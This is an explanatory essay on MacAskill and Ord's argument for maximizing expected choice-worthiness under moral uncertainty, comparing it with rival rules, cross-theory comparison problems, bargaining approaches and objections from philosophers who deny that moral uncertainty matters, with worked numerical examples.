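# MacAskill and Ord's "Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?"

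## What the paper claims and how the rule works

A small part of moral philosophy is about what people should do when they don't know which acts are right. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018), the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord defend an answer for a limited range of cases. In their opening example, Michael has £20. He could eat at a nice restaurant, or eat at home and pay for four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria. He knows every relevant fact about what the money would do, but he doesn't know how strong his obligations to distant strangers are, so he can't tell whether he must give the £20 away or may spend it on dinner.

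More research on malaria wouldn't help him, because his uncertainty is normative. Normative uncertainty is uncertainty about what one has most reason to do even when one knows all the relevant facts. It includes moral uncertainty, which is its main case, and doubts about what is good for oneself. Empirical uncertainty concerns non-moral facts, such as what an act will cause. Governments face moral uncertainty too. Ministers might know exactly how a carbon tax would hurt people now and help people later, and still not know how to weigh one group against the other.

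### The thesis and its terms

Roughly, MacAskill and Ord hold that Michael should average each option's value across moral views, weighting each view by his confidence in it, and choose the option with the highest average. Stating the rule exactly requires a few definitions.

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1. Choice-worthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, all things considered, according to a given theory. A "theory" can be a complete system such as utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare. It can also be a view on a single contested point, such as whether killing is morally equivalent to letting die, so Michael doesn't need a worked-out philosophy for the framework to apply to him. For most of the paper, an option is permissible on a theory only if no alternative is more choice-worthy on that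 theory, which makes any option short of the best wrong, though perhaps only slightly.

MacAskill and Ord call their account partial because it applies only under two conditions. The first is that every theory in which the person has credence measures choice-worthiness on an interval scale, where the sizes of differences are meaningful but the zero point is arbitrary. In Celsius, for example, the rise from 10 to 30 degrees is twice the rise from 10 to 20, and this remains true after converting to Fahrenheit, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A theory that only ranks options from best to worst fails this condition.

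The theories must also be comparable, so that it makes sense to say, for example, that the difference between two options on one theory is three times the difference between two options on another. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) call this unit-comparability in *Moral Uncertainty*, the book that grew out of this work. Some philosophers deny that theories are ever comparable in this way. Where either condition fails, the average that the rule uses is undefined, and MacAskill and Ord turn to other methods they develop elsewhere.

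In his doctoral thesis, MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, wrote the average out as a formula. With theories T₁ to Tₙ, the expected choice-worthiness of an option A is

EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + … + C(Tₙ) × CWₙ(A)

where C(T₁) is the person's credence in the first theory and CW₁(A) is the choice-worthiness of A on that theory. Maximize Expected Choice-worthiness, or MEC, is then the rule that an option is appropriate if and only if no alternative has a higher expected choice-worthiness, where the theories can be compared.

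"Appropriate" is a technical term for what a rational and morally conscientious person would choose given the same options and beliefs, whichever moral theory is true. MacAskill explains in the thesis that he avoided "ought" because one act can be more appropriate than another but not more "oughty". "Appropriate" also left open whether the norms in question belong to morality or to rationality. MacAskill and colleagues later spelled out both readings. On the moral reading, a second level of moral obligation governs what people should do when they are unsure about the first. On the rational reading, the norms concern what it makes sense to do for someone who prefers acting rightly to acting wrongly and who minds serious wrongs more than minor ones. This description partly builds in the weighing of stakes, since it assumes that the person's preferences already vary with the gravity of the wrong.

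### Why think there are such norms at all?

MacAskill and Ord give two reasons to reject the view that Michael should simply do whatever the true moral theory requires, regardless of his doubts.

In one example, Jane is choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto, which she would enjoy equally. MacAskill and Ord stipulate that animal welfare has no moral value and that Jane has high credence in this. But she also finds it plausible that animal welfare matters, in which case the risotto is the better choice. They think it very clear that Jane would, in some sense, act incorrectly if she ordered the foie gras. Ordering it isn't wrong according to the true moral theory, so the mistake must lie in how her choice fits her credences.

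This verdict follows from Dominance, the principle that one option is more appropriate than another if it is more choice-worthy on some theories in which a person has credence and equally choice-worthy on all the others. MEC yields the same result. If Jane has credence c in the view that animals matter, and the risotto is better by d on that view, then the risotto's expected choice-worthiness is higher by c × d, which is positive for any nonzero c, however small.

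Jane's case is evidence that some norm exists, but it leaves the norm's content almost entirely open. She gives up nothing by ordering the risotto, and nobody has to measure how bad ordering the foie gras would be. Someone who used moral doubts only to break ties would also order the risotto.

The other reason is that people need guidance they can act on. This argument rests on a kind of example that the philosopher Frank Jackson made famous in 1991. Jill, a physician, has a patient with a minor skin complaint and three drugs to choose from. Drug A will relieve the complaint but not completely cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. A perfect cure is worth +100, a partial one +90 and death −100 in *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that MacAskill co-wrote. If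 B and C are equally likely to be the cure, each has an expected value of 0, compared with 90 for A. Jill should prescribe A, although she knows that one of the other two drugs would do better.

Philosophers use the term "Jackson case" for a choice like this, in which the sensible option is one that the chooser knows is not the best. "Give him whichever drug will cure him" is true advice in a way, but Jill can't follow it. So it seems there must be norms that depend on what she believes, as well as any that depend only on the facts. MacAskill and Ord extend this reasoning to morality. People are often as unsure which moral norms are true as they are about what their acts will cause, and telling them to "do what's right given your beliefs about the facts" is no more use to them than the drug advice is to Jill.

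### Susan and the medicine

To make the point, MacAskill and Ord use a case where the doubt is about the patients rather than the drugs. Susan is a doctor with one vial of medicine and two patients dying of the same condition: Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. If Anne gets the whole vial, she survives with a disability, at half the welfare she would have if healthy. If Charlotte gets it, she recovers completely. If Susan splits it, both survive at slightly less than half of full welfare. Susan is certain that welfare should be combined by adding it up. She is unsure only whether a chimpanzee's welfare counts as much as a human's or not at all, and she gives each view a credence of 50%. She has to act now and can't learn anything more.

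MacAskill and Ord give the welfare levels and describe the options in words, from "permissible" to "extremely wrong". Applying the formula to their figures produces the following results.

| Option | Anne's welfare | Charlotte's welfare | Choice-worthiness if chimpanzees don't count | Choice-worthiness if they count fully | Expected choice-worthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all to Anne | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
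| B: split the drug | 49 | 49 | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| C: all to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the drug (option B) wins easily under MEC, even though it isn't the best act on either view. It falls 1 point short of A if chimpanzees don't count, and 2 points short of C if they do. So Susan knows before she acts that B is slightly wrong. But B avoids the 50% chance of falling 50 points short that she would face with either A or C. MacAskill and Ord think it would be "morally reckless" of her to take that risk.

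The verdict hardly depends on the even split of credence. Let p be Susan's credence that chimpanzee welfare counts fully. Option A scores 50 whatever p is, B scores 49 + 49p, and C scores 100p. B beats A once p is above 1/49, or about 2%, and it beats C until p reaches 49/51, or about 96%. To justify giving Anne the whole vial, Susan would have to be roughly 98% sure that Charlotte's welfare counts for nothing. MacAskill and colleagues cite psychological research in which subjects who claimed to be 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the time. The researchers could check the answers to their questions, so applying the finding to ethics takes an extra step, but I think it is a reasonable one.

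Splitting the drug wins under MEC here because it is nearly as good as the best option on each view, not because it is a compromise. If dividing the vial left each patient at 30 instead of 49, option B would score 45 at even credence and lose to both alternatives. It would not have the highest score at any other level of credence either. A doctor who was certain that a chimpanzee's welfare counts exactly half as much as a human's would give the three options the same scores as MEC does, 50, 73.5 and 50, and for her splitting the drug would simply be the best act. Under MEC, Susan should act as that doctor would, though she has no credence in the half-weight view.

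The example also shows why the rule needs a common unit but not a common zero. At even credence, adding 1,000 to every score in the column where chimpanzees count fully raises each option's average by 500, so the order stays the same. Multiplying that column by 25 instead puts C ahead of B, by 1,250 to 1,249.5. Nothing in Susan's case justifies that rescaling, because her two views agree about how much Anne's welfare matters and differ only over Charlotte's. Anne's welfare therefore provides a common unit. Other pairs of theories have much less in common on which to base one.

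MacAskill and colleagues add a variation that strengthens the case. Suppose Susan could pay $5 for a letter from her future self, written after a long period of moral reflection, explaining what she came to believe about chimpanzees and why. It seems obvious that she should buy it. But whether or not chimpanzees count, buying the letter and then doing the right thing is worse than just doing the right thing, because it wastes $5. Someone who thinks the only norm is to do what is in fact right therefore has trouble explaining why she should pay. Under MEC, she should pay because the letter improves her expected result. If it settled the question, she could expect 75 points on average (50 if chimpanzees don't count, 100 if they do) instead of 73.5, so it would be worth buying at any price below 1.5 points of welfare.

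All of this still rests on intuitions about cases, and it gives a reader who doesn't share them little reason to change her mind. MacAskill and Ord acknowledge this. They claim only a prima facie case for norms that take moral uncertainty into account, and say they mean to explore the idea more than to defend it at length. Philosophers such as Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman doubt that any such norms exist.

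### Where the paper came from

Catholic theologians argued over a version of this problem in the seventeenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the cautious Jansenists held that people should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. The more permissive Jesuits would allow an act if, for instance, the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the one forbidding it.

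Interest in the subject revived in the late twentieth century, and Lockhart (2000) wrote the first modern book on it, adapting decision theory to moral doubt. Ross (2006), in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, argued that whether to act on a theory depends on how much is at stake according to it as well as how probable it is. Sepielli (2010), in *Along an imperfectly-lighted path*, objected that choosing the act most likely to be right ignores how serious a mistake might be, and proposed choosing the act with the highest expected value.

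MacAskill finished his Oxford thesis in February 2014. Its first chapter already contains much of the paper's argument, though there the £20 is MacAskill's own and the restaurant is Indian. He credits Ord with giving him the confidence to take up the topic, starting with a five-hour conversation in a graveyard at St Edmund Hall, Oxford. *Noûs* published MacAskill and Ord's paper online on 14 July 2018 and in print in June 2020. Their book with Krister Bykvist, one of MacAskill's two thesis supervisors, also came out in 2020. Its second chapter draws heavily on the paper but changes Michael's name to Alice.

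Maximizing expected choice-worthiness was not a new idea by 2018. MacAskill and Ord complained that philosophers often treated it as the "default" view but offered little positive argument for it. They argue for it partly by attacking its two main competitors, which are following the theory one finds most credible and choosing the option most likely to be permissible.

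## The rival rules, and why the stakes should count

### Following the theory one finds most credible

Someone unsure which moral view is right could pick the most likely one and live by it. Edward Gracely proposed this in 1996, in one of the earliest modern papers on moral uncertainty, and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a more careful version in 2014. Under this rule, called My Favorite Theory (MFT), an option is appropriate if and only if the theory in which a person has the highest credence permits it. Gustafsson points out in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022) that many people who call themselves Kantians or utilitarians already behave roughly this way. People who follow MFT also avoid having to compare what is at stake on different theories.

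MacAskill and Ord describe two faults in the simple version of MFT that they think can be fixed. The first arises when theories tie. Suppose John is split 50/50 between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. If he may follow either, he could sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. Gustafsson and Torpman prevent this by excluding whichever of the tied theories he violated most recently. The second fault is a conflict with Dominance. Suppose a person's 60% theory permits both A and B, while her 40% theory permits only A. She has nothing to lose by choosing A, yet MFT lets her choose B. To fix this, she would consult her second-favorite theory whenever her favorite permits every option, and so on down the list.

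MacAskill and Ord think My Favorite Theory (MFT) fails because its verdicts depend on how one counts theories. In one example, Sophie can kill one person to save ten. She has 60% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which she should kill and 40% in a non-consequentialist view on which she must not, so under MFT she should kill. She then learns of a subtle distinction between two forms of utilitarianism and divides her 60% equally between them. The distinction has no bearing on whether she should kill, since killing is right on both forms. But non-consequentialism is now her favorite theory, at 40% against 30% and 30%, so under MFT she must refrain.

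Gustafsson and Torpman answer with a rule for telling theories apart. Two theories are versions of the same theory only if the person is certain never to face a choice on which they disagree. This removes the arbitrariness but divides theories very finely. Suppose Tracy must choose between a larger total benefit, shared unequally, and a slightly smaller one, shared equally. She has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 98% in prioritarianism, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. She doesn't know exactly how much more, so she has 1% credence in each of 98 possible weightings, which disagree only in rare cases. Equal shares are right on all 98. But the rule counts each weighting as a separate theory, which makes utilitarianism her favorite, so under MFT she should choose the unequal shares, which she is 98% sure is wrong.

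Gustafsson replies that this objection implicitly relies on one of two ideas. The first is that people should do what is most likely to be right, which is a rival rule with its own problems. The second is that the 98 versions belong together, but then there is a preferred way of grouping theories after all, and MFT can adopt it. He adds that a bias against theories with an arbitrary element, such as an exact prioritarian weighting, may be justified, because arbitrariness counts against a theory.

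The reply has some force. MacAskill and Ord can't treat near-certain wrongness as decisive, since they want Susan to split her vial even though she is certain that doing so is slightly wrong. Under MEC, Tracy should choose equal shares only if the stakes under utilitarianism are no more than 49 times those under prioritarianism. But Gustafsson still needs a workable way for MFT to group theories. The philosopher Christian Tarsney suggests pooling the theories that can be compared with one another and following the most credible pool. MacAskill and colleagues answer that if none of Tracy's theories are comparable, each is a pool of its own, so she would still follow the 2% theory.

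### Choosing the option most likely to be permissible

Under My Favorite Option, or MFO, an option is appropriate if and only if no alternative is more likely to be permissible. Lockhart considered and rejected this rule in his book. MFO handles Sophie and Tracy easily, because dividing a theory doesn't change its total credence.

MacAskill and Ord object that MFO can lead someone, through steps that each look reasonable, to a result certainly worse than where she began. Ursula divides her credence almost equally among three theories that judge acts by their consequences. The last column shows each option's expected choice-worthiness, assuming the theories share a unit.

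| Option | T₁ (33%) | T₂ (33%) | T₃ (34%) | Expected choice-worthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.00 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2.68 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.32 |
| A′ | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 |

Ursula has A and can swap it for B. B is better on T₂ and T₃, so it is 67% likely to be the right choice, and she swaps. She can then swap B for C, which is better on T₁ and T₂, and C for A′, which is better on T₁ and T₃. She makes both swaps and ends up one point below A on every theory. Further rounds of this sequence, which philosophers call a money pump, could leave her with something very bad.

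Under MEC, Ursula would keep A. MFT protects her too, because on T₃, her favorite theory, she should take B and then keep it.

A natural response is that Ursula should look ahead. If she knows which offers are coming, she can see that accepting C will lead her to A′, so her second choice is in effect between B and A′. B is better on T₂ and T₃, so she stops at B after one swap, and B isn't worse than A on every theory. MacAskill and Ord accept that foresight helps in simple cases like this one, but they cite the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz's result that it fails in more complex ones.

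Ursula doesn't appear in the chapter on MEC in the 2020 book. In that chapter, MacAskill and colleagues accept that their wider account, which also covers theories that can't be compared, can be intransitive across choices. When each pair of options comes up separately, it can favor B over A, C over B and A over C. Later in the book they call money-pump arguments "of dubious cogency", citing Arif Ahmed's defense of cyclic preferences. Gustafsson thinks that a very modest amount of looking ahead defeats that defense. Whether or not Ahmed's defense works, it's awkward to use Ursula's case to reject MFO because of cycles while tolerating cycles elsewhere.

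### The case for weighing stakes

Both versions of the Oxford argument contain a simpler case against My Favorite Theory and My Favorite Option. Suppose a person has 51% credence in T₁ and 49% in T₂. On T₁, option A is permissible and option B is slightly wrong. On T₂, A is gravely wrong and B is permissible. Under either rival rule she should choose A, because it is more likely to be permissible. She would then run a 49% risk of a grave wrong to avoid a 51% risk of a slight one, which MacAskill and Ord consider reckless.

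MacAskill and Ord endorse comparativism, the view that what is appropriate depends both on credences and on how much is at stake according to each theory. This claim is weaker than MEC, since a rule that gave extra weight to the worst possible wrongs would also be comparativist.

The example doesn't require precise measurement, since B has the higher expected choice-worthiness as long as the grave wrong is more than 51/49 times as bad as the slight one, or about 4% worse. But the person does need to put the two wrongs on a common scale, and defenders of MFT deny that she can. Moral theories typically don't include a rate for converting their values into those of other theories, so Gustafsson regards any such rate as arbitrary. If stakes can't be meaningfully compared across theories, the argument from stakes can't be made.

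### Can anyone compare stakes across theories?

MacAskill and Ord respond with cases where comparing the importance of an act between theories looks easy. In a famous article on famine, Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries must give far more to the distant poor. His view there differs from common-sense morality only in how much importance it attaches to such giving. So it seems obvious that giving to Oxfam matters more on Singer's view than on the common-sense one. The two views agree about everything else, including how wrong it is to steal for personal gain, and this agreement supplies the common unit.

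Their other example compares utilitarianism with a variant that adds up everyone's well-being except Richard Nixon's. Both theories count everyone else's well-being in the same way, so there is only one plausible way to put their values on a common scale.

These cases show that comparison is sometimes possible, but not how often, and MacAskill and Ord concede that it may fail even between closely related theories. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the mean. Suppose one unit of total well-being is worth the same as one unit of average well-being. The philosopher Brian Hedden, whom MacAskill and colleagues quote, imagines a policy that raises the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness. Total happiness doubles, so the gain on the total view is billions of times the loss on the average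 view. Under MEC, a person should support the policy unless she is more than 99.99999999% sure of the average view. If the two theories are instead matched in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view settles almost every real decision.

Even utilitarianism and prioritarianism, the theories in Tracy's case, are hard to put on a common scale. MacAskill and colleagues suppose that a drug would give each of two people nine more years of life, and that prioritarianism values a life at the square root of its length. If both people are 16, saving the second as well as the first adds 9 units of value under utilitarianism and 1 under prioritarianism (√25 − √16). If both are 64, it still adds 9 under utilitarianism but only about 0.54 under prioritarianism. If we set the exchange rate so that the theories agree on the value of saving the second person, it is 9 to 1 when both are 16 and nearly 17 to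 1 when both are 64.

MacAskill has suggested that every theory's values lie on a universal scale of choice-worthiness, much as all electric charges lie on one physical scale. Gustafsson grants this for the sake of argument but argues that some arbitrariness would remain. On such a scale, two versions of utilitarianism could rank all acts identically, with everything mattering twice as much on one as on the other. The usual arguments for utilitarianism don't favor either version. A person would therefore have no good reason to divide her credence between them one way rather than another, yet under MEC her choices could depend on how she divided it.

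In 2020, the philosopher Jennifer Carr proposed doing without theories. People would instead assign credences to hypotheses about how choice-worthy particular acts are relative to one another, for instance that an act is acceptable, bad or monstrous. These hypotheses already share a scale, so nobody has to join two scales together. In a later manuscript, *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Carr calls the lack of a common unit the "easy" problem. All the proposed solutions face objections and none is generally accepted, but Carr thinks there are enough proposals to justify some optimism.

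### What to do when comparison fails

In their book, MacAskill and colleagues borrow from voting theory, rather than falling back on MFT or MFO, when MEC can't be applied. They treat each theory as a voter whose vote is weighted by the person's credence in it.

For theories that only rank options, MacAskill and Ord use the Borda rule. An option's score on a theory is the number of options below it minus the number above it, and the person averages these scores, weighting each theory by her credence in it. Their example is Julia, a judge facing a crowd that will riot if she acquits a man she believes is innocent. She can convict him, order a retrial or acquit him. She has 35% credence in a theory that ranks the options in that order, 34% in one that ranks them retrial, acquit, convict, and 31% in one that ranks them acquit, retrial, convict. Under both MFT and MFO she should convict, although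 she has 65% credence in theories that rank conviction last, so these rules can look bad even where nobody can measure stakes. The Borda rule favours a retrial, which scores 0.68, against −0.08 for acquittal and −0.60 for conviction.

When each theory has its own scale but the scales can't be compared, MacAskill and Ord use variance normalization. They stretch or shrink each theory's scores until the variance, a standard measure of spread, is the same for all of them, and then take the credence-weighted average. This is meant to give equally credible theories equal influence. Suppose one theory scores three options 10, 9 and 0, and another, equally credible, scores them 0, 90 and 100. Equalizing the variances shrinks the second set to 0, 9 and 10. The averages are then 5, 9 and 5, so the middle option wins. The Borda rule would produce a three-way tie, because it ignores how close the middle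 option comes to the best on each theory.

Carr objects that using the Borda rule amounts to inventing sizes for the value differences between options when a theory doesn't provide any. Carr also doubts that many credible theories only rank options. Such a theory could rank donating $5,000 to an anti-malaria charity above donating $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but it couldn't imply that the bombing was much worse than the smaller donation. Carr proposes representing theories with incomplete scales by ranges of values instead of single numbers. But when theories only rank options, this method tends to rule out very little.

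Gustafsson has a more damaging objection, which applies to both MFT and the Oxford fallbacks. A person starts with 50% credence in each of two theories. She knows that a new philosophical argument will soon raise her credence in one of them by ε (less than 25 percentage points), but not which one. Her options will depend on what she learns. If ε is 10 percentage points, she faces the following choices.

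| What she learns | Option | Value on T₁ | Value on T₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument favors T₁, now at 60% | Up | 5 | 1 |
| | Down | 4 | 4 |
| The argument favors T₂, now at 60% | Up | 1 | 5 |
| | Down | 4 | 4 |

Under MFT she will go up whatever she learns. Suppose T₁ is true. The argument then has a 60% chance of favoring T₁ and a 40% chance of favoring T₂, so going up each time is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Going down each time is worth 4. By symmetry, the figures are the same if T₂ is true. So by following MFT she carries out a plan with a lower expected value than the opposite plan on every theory she has any credence in. This result doesn't depend on comparing values across theories, since 3.4 and 4 are both values on a single theory.

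MFO leads to the same plan. So do the Borda rule and variance normalization, because with only two options they give every theory the same gap between better and worse, and credence alone decides. In the original case the stakes depend on the news, which is odd, but Gustafsson builds a longer version where they don't. In that version, with ε at 0.1, the rules lead to a plan worth 5.3 on each theory when another is worth 6.

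She could avoid the problem by scoring whole plans at the outset and sticking to the best one. Gustafsson shows that this works for the Borda rule and for the rule that gives every theory the same best score and the same worst score. But what she should do later would then depend partly on options she could no longer reach, which he finds implausible.

MEC avoids the trap even if the exchange rate is arbitrary, provided she keeps it fixed. In the case above, going up when the argument favors T₁ maximizes expected choice-worthiness only if a unit on T₂ is worth less than half a unit on T₁. Going up when it favors T₂ does so only if a unit on T₂ is worth more than two units on T₁. No single rate satisfies both conditions. Gustafsson, who had defended MFT eight years earlier, therefore rejects it and allows that maximizing expected value might still be the best approach, despite its arbitrariness.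 He also leaves open that it may be irrational to have credence in more than one moral theory.

This supports MEC more than it supports the system MacAskill and colleagues built around it. It gives people a reason to adopt some exchange rate even when none seems correct, whereas the book recommends other methods in those cases.

### Bargaining between theories

Other philosophers treat moral uncertainty as a disagreement to settle by compromise. One early proposal was a "moral parliament", in which imaginary representatives of each theory vote on what to do. Ord co-wrote an account of it in 2021. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt later explored having the representatives bargain, and concluded that bargaining was neither clearly better nor clearly worse than MEC.

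In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) start with Jane, who has a fortune to give away and is torn between a theory that favors deworming pills for distant children and one that favors local soup kitchens. They think she should divide the money in proportion to her credences. MEC rarely leads to such a split. Suppose she has 60% credence in the first theory, and on each theory a dollar is worth 5 if it goes to the preferred cause and 1 if it goes to the other cause. A dollar for deworming is then worth 3.4 on average and a dollar for soup kitchens 2.6, so under MEC all the money goes to deworming.

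Kaczmarek and colleagues give each representative a share of Jane's money matching her credence in that representative's theory, and let the representatives trade. If one wants to fund fertility treatment and the other contraception, their separate spending would cancel out, so both would gain by agreeing to buy bed nets instead. When several deals are possible, a solution devised by the mathematician John Nash selects one. With two sides, it picks the deal with the highest product of their gains. Doubling every value on one theory doubles all the products and leaves their order unchanged, so the theories don't need a common unit of value.

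For choices where there is nothing to divide, each representative instead gets a chance of making the decision equal to the person's credence in the theory. Suppose 10 giraffes are in one flooding mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. A rescuer can save all the giraffes, save all the canaries, or do nothing, in which case 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive. She is evenly split between a view on which all the animals count equally and one on which a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe. A coin toss between the two rescues is worth 15 on the first view and 7.5 on the second. Doing nothing is worth 18 and 9, so both representatives would agree to it. (Kaczmarek and colleagues put these last values at 16 and 8, which doesn't match the number of survivors but leads to the same deal.)

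This is a Jackson case, and many philosophers accept MEC because of such cases. MEC gives the same answer here, since doing nothing averages 13.5 and saving the canaries averages 12.5. But if bargaining gives that answer too, the case can't show that MEC is the right rule. The same goes for Susan's case, because her representatives would also agree to split the vial. Splitting it is worth 49 and 98 on her two views, compared with 25 and 75 for a coin toss between the patients.

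Bargaining does less well in the 51/49 case. With only two options, whatever one representative gains the other loses, so there is no deal to make. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that the person can then either hold the lottery or take the option it would most probably select. One of the three finds holding the lottery plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". The second method, like MFO, selects the option that is 49% likely to be gravely wrong.

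Stakes can have more influence when representatives trade across several decisions, but then the verdict depends on which decisions the person considers together. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must choose between killing one person and letting two die, and between giving $1 million to homeless people and giving it to reduce the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between a utilitarian theory, on which the donation decision matters much more, and a common-sense theory, on which the killing decision matters much more. If she takes the decisions together, each representative gives way on the one that matters less to it, so she lets the two die and funds work on extinction risk. If she takes them separately, bargaining favors neither option in either decision. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that her options are whatever plans she can decide on now, and these would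 cover both decisions.

Gustafsson's case challenges this answer. If the person bargains only after hearing the new argument, taking the more probable option gives her the plan worth 3.4 on each theory, and holding the lottery gives her one worth 3.64, which is still less than 4. For her to do better, her representatives would have to agree on a plan beforehand, and she would have to keep to it after her credences had changed.

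## Treating moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, and the threat of a regress

To get from comparativism to the more specific MEC, MacAskill and Ord argue that people should treat moral uncertainty just as they treat uncertainty about facts.

### The argument from parity

The argument goes as follows.

1. People can be unsure about many kinds of proposition: necessary or contingent, knowable by reflection or only by observation, about biology or about something else. The kind normally makes no difference to which decision theory they should use.
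2. It would be arbitrary to make an exception for moral propositions alone.
3. So people should use the same decision theory for moral uncertainty as for empirical uncertainty.
4. The standard theory for empirical uncertainty is expected utility theory, on which a person should choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average value.
5. So MEC is the default rule for moral uncertainty, wherever people can compare what is at stake on different theories.

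Sepielli made a similar argument in 2010. MacAskill and Ord care more about step 3 than about step 5. They don't take sides between expected utility theory and a rival proposed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, which lets people give extra weight to an option's worse possible results. They say people should weight moral risks in this way if and only if Buchak is right about how to handle uncertainty about facts.

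Buchak's theory would change some verdicts. In one simple version, a cautious person evaluates an option by taking its worst result and adding the possible gain multiplied by the square of the gain's probability, instead of the probability itself. Under this rule, Susan should split her vial rather than give it all to Anne only if her credence that chimpanzees count fully is above one in seven, or about 14%. Under MEC, the threshold is 2%.

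The squared rule also requires more comparison between theories than MEC does. To identify an option's worst result, Susan has to know which theory gives it the lower score, so she must compare levels of choice-worthiness, not just differences. If 1,000 is subtracted from every score in the column where chimpanzees count fully, nothing changes under MEC, but the threshold under the squared rule falls from 14% to about 1%. MacAskill and colleagues leave comparisons of level out of their book. So if Buchak is right, parity may hold but give people usable advice less often than MEC would.

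To justify using the plain average, MacAskill and colleagues suggest adapting Martin Peterson's derivation of expected utility theory. The derivation assumes from the start that outcomes have values on an interval scale. Decision theorists usually count this against it, but maximizing expected choice-worthiness relies on such a scale anyway.

### Betting on a digit of π

One could resist step 2 by pointing out that moral truths are necessary. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but utilitarianism is either necessarily true or necessarily false, so its chance of being true is either 1 or 0.

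MacAskill and Ord reply that mathematical truths are necessary too. Suppose someone offers a bet that pays $10 if the 1000th digit of π is a 7. A person who hasn't worked it out should have a credence of 0.1, since the ten digits seem to turn up equally often, and so should be willing to pay up to $1. (The 1000th decimal is in fact a 9. The bet would lose, but $1 was still a fair price for someone who didn't know.)

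This seems right, though it raises a technical problem, because standard probability theory gives every necessary truth a probability of 1. MacAskill and colleagues concede in a footnote that they have to depart from that theory, and leave building a replacement for another time. They add that anyone who thinks people can reasonably be unsure about mathematics has the same problem.

The bet also differs from moral choices in that the bettor can base a credence on the frequency of the digits. Michael has no similar basis for deciding how confident to be that he must give away his £20. So the example supports using expected values once people have moral credences, but it doesn't help them find those credences.

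### The view that moral uncertainty is irrelevant

Several philosophers think there are good reasons for the exception that MacAskill and Ord call arbitrary. These philosophers, whom Robinson calls "Excluders" in *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant If Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?*, hold that a person's uncertainty about facts affects what she ought to do but her uncertainty about morality doesn't.

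One of their reasons concerns blame. Hedden (2016), in *Does mite make right?*, argues that some ordinary facts are impossible for anyone to know and that innocent ignorance of them is an excuse. Moral truths can in principle be known, so ignorance of them arguably isn't an excuse. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who believes a wrong act is required doesn't care enough about what makes it wrong. Hitler, for example, would still have been to blame if he had been certain he was acting rightly.

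MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty doesn't excuse anyone. But they say Susan has considered all the evidence and arguments available to her and still can't tell whether chimpanzees count morally, and nobody can expect more of her than that. Even if she were to blame for her ignorance, she would still have to choose, and her blame wouldn't settle whether some ways of choosing are better than others.

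Brian Weatherson objects that hedging shows the wrong kind of motive. In his view, good people care about keeping promises and helping the needy, and someone who cares about "doing right" as such is a moral fetishist. MacAskill and colleagues answer that a good person can care about both, and that Weatherson himself allows people to avoid an act because it might be cowardly or might be free riding. Suppose someone is sure compassion is a virtue but unsure whether machismo is a virtue or a vice. It would be unreasonable for her to choose the macho act over the compassionate one, and she can see this without thinking about rightness as such. Granting this is a large concession for an Excluder, because her doubt about machismo is a moral one.

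MacAskill and Ord also suspect that Weatherson and Harman are attacking a straw man by rejecting a *moral* "ought" that depends on moral uncertainty, when most defenders of such norms mean a *rational* one. This seems unfair, since Tarsney's *Metanormative Regress* quotes Harman and Hedden making broader claims, including Hedden's claim that "no normatively interesting sense of ought" depends on uncertainty about fundamental moral facts.

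### When moral and factual doubts mix

MacAskill and Ord's most distinctive argument against the Excluders is about a person who can't tell whether her doubt is factual or moral. Sophie is now deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that she shouldn't eat an animal if it is a person, but she isn't sure whether chickens are persons. She has no idea whether this is because she doesn't know what chickens can experience, which is a factual question, or because she doesn't know what makes something a person in the morally relevant sense.

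With Robinson's figures, what Sophie ought to do can depend on whether her doubt is factual or moral. Suppose eating the chicken is worth −10 if chickens are persons and +2 if they aren't, abstaining is worth 0, and Sophie thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. If her doubt is factual, everyone agrees that she should use the average value of eating, which is −4, and abstain. If it is moral, an Excluder looks only at the moral truth, so if chickens are not in fact persons, eating is worth +2 and Sophie ought to eat. It could then make sense for her to spend a lot of time and money finding out which kind of doubt she has before she orders dinner, which MacAskill and Ord find bizarre.

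Robinson offers the Excluders three replies. First, many people who think moral uncertainty matters also think that exact credences matter, so they too must sometimes tell a person to investigate her own state of mind. Second, an Excluder can deny that Sophie has any reason to investigate. If her doubt is moral, what she ought to do depends on a moral truth she doesn't know, and learning that her doubt is moral won't reveal that truth. Third, an Excluder can accept that Sophie should investigate and admit that this is a little odd, but deny that this is enough to refute the view.

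The reply that Sophie has no reason to investigate works only if her doubt turns out to be moral. If she learned that it was factual, she would know that she should abstain, so investigating could be worthwhile for her. The other two replies are fair, and they show that the case is evidence against the Excluders rather than a refutation.

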